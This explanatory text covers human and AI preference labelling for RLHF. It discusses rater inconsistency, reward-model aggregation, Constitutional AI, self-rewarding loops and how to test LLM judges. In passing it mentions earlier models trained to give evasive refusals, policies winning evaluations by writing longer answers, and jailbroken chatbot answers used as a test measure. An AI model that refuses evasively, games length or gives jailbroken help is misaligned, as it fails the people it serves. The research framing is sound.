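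The software should show the two answers in random order, so that a habit of picking the left-hand answer doesn't favour one model. It should also show some pairs again later with the order reversed. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. The paper also recommends an "unsure" option, since frequent use suggests that an item is ambiguous or a criterion is vague.

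In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were. To catch inattentive raters, the study repeated some pairs in reverse order and included pairs of identical answers. In the first round, raters gave all 16 identical pairs the top similarity score.

Before any training starts, developers should set aside part of the data and not use it in any later development step, including writing an automatic judge's prompt. Splitting the labels at random is not enough, because closely related labels can end up on both sides of the split. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer. All the comparisons from one ranking should also stay on the same side. When the team shuffled these comparisons into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. Holding out all the labels from some raters tests whether the score works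 for people whose labels were not used to build it.

Each record should show who made the judgement, when, and in what order the answers appeared. Without the rater's identity, researchers can't tell whether conflicting judgements came from one inconsistent rater or from two raters who disagree. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference datasets often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify the rater and usually lack any measure of the rater's state or of what the rater had already seen.

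### The ceiling that disagreement sets

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. Screening therefore did not make raters agree more. Expertise did not remove disagreement either, since researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the correlation between raters was 0.69 for similarity of form but 0.45 for similarity of meaning.

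It is tempting to read 73% as the highest accuracy any score could reach, but the ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible score always chooses the answer most raters prefer, so it matches a single rater's label with probability p, the share of raters who prefer that answer. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time and opinion splits the same way on every pair of answers, p is 0.836 and the best possible score matches 83.6% of labels. If raters are instead unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 72.6% of the time, but the best possible score matches only 72.6% of labels. Any other mixture gives a maximum between these two values.

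The published averages therefore don't show whether the InstructGPT reward models, which were 72.4% accurate on familiar contractors, were almost at the ceiling or 11 points below it. Collecting several labels per pair would show which, and using the majority label would raise the ceiling. If 83.6% of raters prefer the same answer in every pair, a majority of five raters will choose that answer 97% of the time. An automatic score can therefore agree with the panel's majority more often than the panel's members agree with one another.

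Raters can agree often and still choose the wrong labels. Two raters who flip coins agree half the time, so researchers also use measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Two attentive raters may also agree because the same confident but wrong answer persuaded both.

### Whether a rating records a preference

All these figures depend on the assumption that a label records the rater's actual preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it often does not, particularly for questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They sort responses into four types. The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, and each shows how one person scored the same answer on different occasions.

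| Type | What the rater is doing | How to detect it | What to do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a preference | Ask again later | Exclude it or give it less weight | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
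| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task or not paying attention | Look for illogical scores and reverse the order | Fix the task or screen the raters | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a view they hold | Check that it stays the same over time, across wordings and on related items | Train on it | A reply agreeing with the user about insurrection: 63 and 85, a real but unsettled view |

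A constructed preference can still be informative. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on this weak preference may be reasonable. Their consistency checks don't detect when raters interpret the same question differently. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both pass. Detecting this difference takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters.

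One measure of inconsistency is how often the same person scores two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, it happened in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%).

The PRISM figure is unreliable. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, gives a rate of 54.9% across 43,933 pairs. The search also matched items by prompt rather than by answer, and it is not inconsistent to give different answers different scores. Of the 136 cases counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers.

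Also requiring the same model left 44 cases. The researchers classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes. But they classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so this pattern largely follows from their method. They also acknowledge that they examined only inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases cannot show how often people are consistent.

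PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the team compared seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs the two requests were meant to be equivalent, but 16.7% of the time a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs one prompt was meant to be worse, but 7.9% of ratings put the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and raters may not have agreed, since their average scores for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65.

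Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency changes the final labels. This time they compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across that rater's randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The team also simulated panels of five raters, labelling each prompt by majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts.

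The removed ratings were not necessarily noise. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes a request for help with self-harm from a request for methods will give more varied scores than one who gives both 100, and will count as less consistent. That may partly explain why the consistent raters were stricter. In an appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, so part of the effect probably comes from changing the panel at all. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model, but harm labels from panels of five depend heavily on who is on the panel.

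Age, politics, education and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Developers therefore can't screen for consistency in advance and have to measure it with repeated items.

### How stable clear choices are

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that many comparisons used in RLHF are of this kind. They cannot test this with either of their datasets, because they analysed scores for single items. Someone who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 another might still always prefer it to an answer that merely echoes the question.

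*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

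The direction of the gap fits the concession, but with so few comparisons, a gap this size could easily be chance. "Much better" did not necessarily mean higher quality here either. The same model wrote both answers, and the researchers had selected pairs that differed in how they used personal information, where preferences are largely a matter of taste. Raters may be far more consistent when one answer contains an obvious error. But a quarter of these strong choices changed within three days, so a confident label does not prove that a preference is stable. For their final tests, the researchers kept only pairs labelled "much better".

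### What one reward does with mixed raters

Even careful, consistent raters would sometimes disagree. In the talk *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin argues that raters often disagree because they hold different viewpoints, not because they make mistakes. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine these viewpoints.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They proved that when hidden context is present, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

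The reason lies in how the fit works. Training adjusts the scores until, for every answer A,

sum of sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = sum of P(A preferred to B)

where both sums run over all the other answers B. The right-hand side is the answer's total win rate in the data. The left-hand side rises with r(A), so the answers with the highest total win rates end up with the highest scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model free to give any answer any score, with a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

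Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest total and gets the highest reward. B's fitted score is about 0.53 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. A policy strongly optimized for this reward will answer B.

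B may be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, notes that by Arrow's theorem, no way of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies all of a natural set of fairness and rationality conditions. Most developers who fit a reward model never consider which voting rule they want.

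The result also depends on which answers the developer happens to sample. Without C, A beats B in the only remaining comparison, even though every rater prefers B to C. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 55% falsely rank the answers A, C, B, the totals become 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, so A gets the top score.

Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Leaving the grant out is a small convenience to the majority and a serious loss to the minority, but comparisons weight each person's preference equally. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however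 many are collected. If the hidden context is only random noise that affects all answers alike, the reward model does rank answers by their average benefit.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to collect several votes on each pair and train on the majority label. In the example, A then wins both its comparisons and gets the top score, and the 45% who like it least have no influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that majority labels also discard the vote margin, so training treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote.

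One proposal is to estimate each rater's reliability and the most probable true preference for each pair, then give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The correction is modest, since even a pair on which raters split evenly gets half the maximum weight. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so a minority of raters who consistently value something different will look unreliable and lose influence.

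Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of scores. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's training data didn't show which criterion applied to each comparison. They measured how often the model scored a jailbroken answer (harmful help that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving) above a safe one. They also checked how well it predicted which answers raters found more helpful.

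| Reward model | Training data | Prefers jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, scoring by the bottom 1% point of the range | Both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from judging each answer by nearly the worst score in its range; the range alone did not help. This method gives the raters who most dislike an answer almost a veto. That suits dangerous requests, but on a contested political question it may favour whichever answer offends nobody. Developers also still need repeated items to tell whether a wide range reflects different values or careless rating.

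Group or personal reward models take the rater's identity as an input. In the example, the 55% would get A and the others B, so everyone would get their first choice. This cannot work where one rule must apply to everyone, such as whether to explain how to make a weapon. Data is also scarce. After filtering, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 821 judgements from 87 people, or about nine each. Ghafouri and colleagues add that personalisation assumes stable preferences, and a model fitted to one person's non-attitudes would only reproduce noise.

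People don't always want a personalised answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the answer that used their personal information 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%. When the prompt told the model to use such information wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A reward model that learned, from other participants, when personal details were welcome predicted 72.8% of clear choices, while a language model prompted to judge predicted 59.6%. The reward model learned general rules about using personal information, which may be more practical than learning each person's tastes from nine labels.

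The last remedy is to choose whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a language model to predict each person's preferences from a profile. The model predicts some people's preferences much less accurately than others', so the researchers spend the budget for human labels where labels should help most. The value of a label depends on how wrong the prediction probably is, how poorly the data represents that person so far, and any extra weight the developer gives to that person's group. In one setting, correcting an error of the same size counts about four times as much for someone whose accuracy score is 0.6 as for someone whose score is 0.9.

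A policy trained with true labels for 20% of comparisons and predictions for the rest recovered 75–86% of the gap between training on predictions alone and training on true labels alone. But this training experiment used synthetic personas whose "human" labels came from the dataset, so the experiment did not test whether real raters would answer as consistently. The method also leaves the developer to choose the weights. The main experiments gave double weight to a random tenth of the personas, but in a real product someone would have to decide which users count for more.

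## Letting a language model give the preference labels

Ding and colleagues used a model's predictions in place of answers from people who had not been asked. AI feedback can go further, with a model supplying every label for a task. Lambert traces AI feedback from its start in pairwise preferences to its later uses in evaluation and rubric-based rewards.

### How a model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses an ordinary language model as the judge, with no special training for the task. Its prompt contains a description of the task, sometimes a few worked examples, the two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The next token should be "1" or "2". The developer reads the probability of each, rather than letting the model choose one, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.6 and "2" has 0.2,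 the label is 0.75 in favour of the first answer.

The developer then swaps the answers and repeats the process, because the order can affect the verdict. Google's largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. If the judge gives answer A 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the final label is the average, 0.7. This soft label preserves the judge's uncertainty. A reward model fits it exactly when A's score is 0.85 above B's, whereas training on a hard label of 1 would keep pushing the scores apart.

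The judge can also explain its reasoning first, in which case the developer adds the explanation to the prompt before reading the two probabilities. For summaries, Lee and colleagues compared the labels with human choices on pairs where the human rater had been confident. A plain request for the better summary gave 76.1% agreement. Defining coherence, accuracy and coverage in the prompt and asking for reasoning raised this to 78.0%. With the definitions but no reasoning, agreement was 77.4%, and adding eight worked examples cut it to 69.8%.

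The format of the question can matter much more. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), one model graded answers out of five using two different prompts. When the prompt told it to add a point for each criterion an answer met, its grades ordered pairs as people had 65.1% of the time. When the prompt told it to choose among five descriptions of quality, they did so 26.6% of the time. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many pairs got equal grades.

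The last step is filtering. Yuan and colleagues dropped pairs whose answers had the same score. A developer can also drop pairs where the verdict changes with the order of the answers. But filtering by the judge's confidence keeps its confident mistakes and removes pairs it scored as close, even though people might have had a clear preference.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used AI labels to make a model less harmful. They replaced all human labels for harm with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. Their starting model had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests.

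1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The team had 182,831 such prompts, of which people had written about 42,000.
2. The team asks the model to critique its own answer under a randomly chosen principle. In the wifi example, the critique notes that the answer invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
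3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. It repeats the critique and revision four times, with a new random principle each time.
4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. This gives the starting policy for reinforcement learning.
5. The starting policy writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, given one of 16 principles for comparing answers, chooses between options (A) and (B). One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities of the two options become a soft label.
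6. A preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, learns from these 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. The policy then trains against its scores, as in ordinary RLHF.

So people still supplied more than 40% of the preference labels. The written critiques may matter less than the method's name suggests. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, asking directly for a revision, without a critique, worked about as well. The team kept the critiques because they made the process easier to inspect.

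Reasoning before the comparison caused a different problem. The judge gave the answer it had argued for a probability close to 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme responses. Limiting every such label to between 40% and 60% solved this. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.41, so no single label implied a large difference in reward.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human harm labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But Anthropic had collected those labels in an earlier project, where it asked raters only to choose the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasive refusals. For the new evaluation, it told raters that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection. Part of the constitutional model's lead therefore probably reflects the earlier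 labelling instructions rather than better judgement by the AI.

Too much training produced harsh replies and stock phrases, such as assurances that users were "valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Changing human labels in the same way would have meant collecting them again.

### What has changed in the constitution

Anthropic originally described using the constitution to guide both the model's revisions of its own answers and the AI's choice of the more harmless answer. In January 2026 it published a new version. According to *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026), the company was moving away from training its model, Claude, to follow a simple list. The new document includes reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said that models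 need to apply broad principles in new situations, not follow specific rules mechanically.

Anthropic now uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations to which it might be relevant, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings serve the same purpose as the comparisons of 2022, but the constitution now also shapes the material and answers the model is trained on. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

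A long explanation gives a judge more guidance in unfamiliar cases than one short principle does, but the judge must also decide which passages matter and how to weigh them. In both cases, the labels reflect the model's reading of what the writers intended, not the preferences of a group of raters. The 2022 team admitted that it had chosen its principles in an ad hoc way for research and wanted a wider group of people to refine them.

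### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels under the same conditions, which Bai and colleagues hadn't done. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model, then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy. Three human evaluators ranked each set of the policies' answers from best to worst.

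Models trained with either kind of label clearly improved on the supervised baseline, which was the same small model before reinforcement learning. Evaluators also preferred longer answers, so the team estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries at equal length | Helpful answers | Helpful answers at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
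| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

With both human and AI labels, more than half of the apparent gain in summarisation came from longer summaries. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after correction for length.

For harmlessness, evaluators judged each answer separately. They rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% for the baseline. A refusal counts as harmless however unhelpful it is, so the higher figure doesn't establish that the policy trained on AI labels was the better assistant.

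The team also tried a direct variant without a reward model. During training, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is

sum over grades i from 1 to 10 of i × P(i)

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the judge puts 20% on a grade of 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the score before rescaling is 7.1. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, this policy beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful answers. A reward model trained on the same small judge's labels gave 68% on summaries, and evaluators preferred the direct version to it 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. The direct method loses nothing in passing the judge's preferences through a second model, and it avoids a reward model that goes stale as the policy's answers change.

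They estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, about 11 times as much. The AI figure is the cost, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, of processing an 830-token prompt twice and generating a 61-token explanation each time. The human figure is Google's list price for having someone read 304 words. Neither includes the cost of writing and testing the prompt or training the raters. AI prices have fallen a lot since then, and Lambert's 2026 figures imply a ratio of more than 100.

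### What a tie does not show

A 50% win rate can mean that people can't tell two policies apart, or that each policy is clearly better on half the prompts. Lee and colleagues made evaluators rank answers without ties, so both cases would produce the same figure.

When the team read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, where the policy trained on AI labels did not. The AI-trained policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post didn't include that question. A follow-up with 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these patterns may not hold in general. If they do, a reader who needs accurate summaries would be better off with the AI-trained policy, and one who wants fluent summaries with the human-trained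 policy, despite the tie.

The reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted 79.3% of unseen human preferences for summaries and 76.0% for helpful answers, compared with 74.2% and 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. The resulting policies still tied. A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. AI labels from the plain summary prompt produced a more accurate reward model than those from the detailed prompt with reasoning, 77.9% against 74.2%, but evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

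Sample size also limits the conclusion. With 500 independent comparisons, a result of 50% is compatible with a true win rate from about 46% to 54%. The win rate also reflects only the faults that evaluators notice.

### When the policy judges its own answers

In one of Lee and colleagues' direct experiments, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Yuan and colleagues turned this into a loop, called self-rewarding training, in which the judge changes along with the policy. They hoped that human raters would no longer limit the reward.

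In "Self-Rewarding Language Models", researchers first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B to answer requests, using 3,200 examples written by people, and to grade answers, using 1,630 examples. The model wrote the grading examples itself, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. In each round, the model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a pair for DPO. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

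| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training on both tasks | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model improved as a judge as well as a writer, which is the main promise of the method. But most of the improvement in judging came from grading examples that were filtered using human rankings. Without these examples, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3.

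The gains in writing are also hard to interpret, because answers more than doubled in length and GPT-4 judged the benchmark. The researchers compared answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and found the same trend, but they used only 50 prompts. Mathematics and reasoning improved little, and the team didn't test safety or go beyond this short run.

### Why the loop can collapse

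Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, trace the main risk to the shared network. Each update meant to improve the answers also changes the judge. Let g be the gradient of the loss used to train the answers, and h the gradient of a loss that measures the judge's errors. A small training step of size η changes the judge's loss by about

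−η × (g · h)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, g · h is positive and the judge improves too. If bad labels turn g far enough away from h, the product is negative and the same step makes the judge worse, so it produces worse labels for the next round. The proof covers only a single step and doesn't establish that the loop must collapse.

To test this, the researchers trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on safety questions, and used GPT-5 as the reference evaluator. They measured answer quality and how often each model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's. With unaltered prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 88.6% to 45.4% with the same method. Stress tests that altered only the training prompts lowered the smaller model's result further, to 39.9% in one test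 and 32.1% in another.

To isolate the effect of bad labels, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the 8B model's correct verdicts. Before the flips, its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Flipping 5% of the correct ones reduced the three-round gain from 2.3 points to 0.3. Flipping 10% turned it into a loss of 6.1 points, and flipping 15% a loss of 13.3.

A control with a frozen judge separates the harm done by the labels from the harm done by the loop, in which the judge keeps changing. Both versions made the same first update, with 15% of the correct verdicts flipped. By the third round, quality had fallen a further 12.8 points with the changing judge but only 0.1 points with the frozen one, so almost all the harm in that case came from the loop.

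The proposed repair limits how far training on answers can alter the judge. Before each round, the method takes 16 fixed question-and-answer pairs and calculates which changes to the network would most directly shift the verdicts on them. It then removes half of each training update's component along those directions:

new update = g − 0.5 × (projection of g onto the verdict directions)

Under the stress tests, this raised final quality by 2.9 to 34.5 points. With unaltered prompts, the 3B model finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, though still below where it started. The other three models finished 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than with ordinary self-rewarding.

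The projection blocks useful changes to the judge as well as harmful ones, and it isn't always better than freezing the judge. In one stress test on the 8B model, a frozen judge scored 87.7% and the projection 85.2%, but on Qwen 2.5 7B the projection scored higher, 81.7% to 79.4%. An easy safeguard is to check a few verdicts in every round. On samples of just 32 answers, verdicts agreed with outside labels 90.5% of the time on average in a healthy run and 73.3% in a failing one. All these results treat GPT-5's verdicts as correct, so they can't reveal an error that GPT-5 shares with the model.

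The theoretical case for self-rewarding, made in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), uses a simpler reward than a judge's written grade or verdict. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Training then makes the model's most probable answers even more probable. This can help if the model has learned more than its typical answers show, and the paper cites experiments in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But a wrong answer also gets a high reward if the model gives it high probability. The analysis also doesn't settle how a judge that writes grades or verdicts will behave as its own network changes.

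Another approach is to give the judge a good reference answer alongside the pair, with instructions for using it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this raised judges' average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1% across 11 open models and five sets of human judgements. Two models trained with DPO on their own judgements of their answers scored an average of 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 higher on Arena-Hard when they judged with references than without. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the training references, so the method still relied on outside supervision.

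### The case for AI labels, and the case against

An AI judge is cheap and applies the same instructions to every pair. People are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they changed about a quarter of even their strong preferences within three days. Written principles also make the aims of training easier to inspect. Bai and colleagues point out that anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, but nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and summarise their combined effect. Someone still has to read a sample of the labels, because the principles don't show how the judge applies them.

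The main objection follows from Lambert's rule of thumb that synthetic labels have little noise but more bias. Suppose people prefer a plain answer to an ornate one in 60% of pairs, but a judge model biased toward ornate prose picks the plain one in only 45%. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of either rate from about 5 points to about half a point, but the judge's rate stays at 45%. With more labels, the reward model more reliably scores ornate answers higher, and the policy learns to write them.

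Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve this. When Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning for each pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed, and 16 samples did no better than 4. Varying the principle, as Bai and colleagues did, can average out the quirks of a particular wording, but not a bias that the model has under every wording. Measuring or correcting such biases requires human judgements of the same pairs.

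How much this matters depends on the task. A slight bias toward ornate prose does little harm in a chatbot, but a repeated error about drug doses or job applicants could affect everyone who uses the model. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgements of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

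## Testing an automatic judge against people

Developers can test whether an automatic judge can replace human raters by having people label a sample of the items it judges. The test has six steps.

1. Draw at least 100 items at random from held-out data of the kind the judge will handle in use.
2. Have at least three people label each item under written instructions, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model wrote which answer.
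3. Run the judge on the same items under the same instructions. Measure how often it agrees with the people, and correct for chance.
4. Check whether the judge predicts the other raters' labels as well as a single human rater does.
5. Swap the two answers in each pair and run the judge again. Then repeat the run several times without changing anything.
6. Break the results down by subject and by group of raters.

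### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects the observed agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

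Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85% of answers. If both use each of two labels half the time, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If both call 90% of answers harmless, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge. The person and the judge each mark 20 of 200 answers as harmful, but they agree on only 5 of them. They also agree on 165 harmless answers, which brings total agreement to 170 of 200, or 85%. The judge still misses three quarters of the answers the person marked as harmful. A judge that called every answer harmless would agree with the person 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

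### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of labelled pairs. MT-Bench has 2,391 expert comparisons of chatbot answers, with ties allowed. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table shows seven of the judges.

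| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias | Verdicts that change when answers swap | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
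| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

Across all 21 judges, kappa on MT-Bench ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, while raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%. The paper's main finding is this gap of 34 to 41 points, which it presents as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability.

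About half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie. If both figures covered the same pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 and kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, as expected with three balanced labels. At that level, a kappa of 0.511 implies that the judge agreed with the experts on 67% of all pairs. Leaving out ties therefore accounts for about 17 points of Gemini's gap, and the correction for chance accounts for about 16.

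If a third of the labels are ties, the same arithmetic implies that Gemini matched only about a third of those ties. In training, such a judge would often supply a preference where people had none.

Norman and colleagues also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. With two balanced labels, kappa equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. This roughly fits the other benchmarks. The average gap was about 10 points on RewardBench, where judges were wrong 9% of the time, and about 24 points on JudgeBench, where they were wrong 21% of the time.

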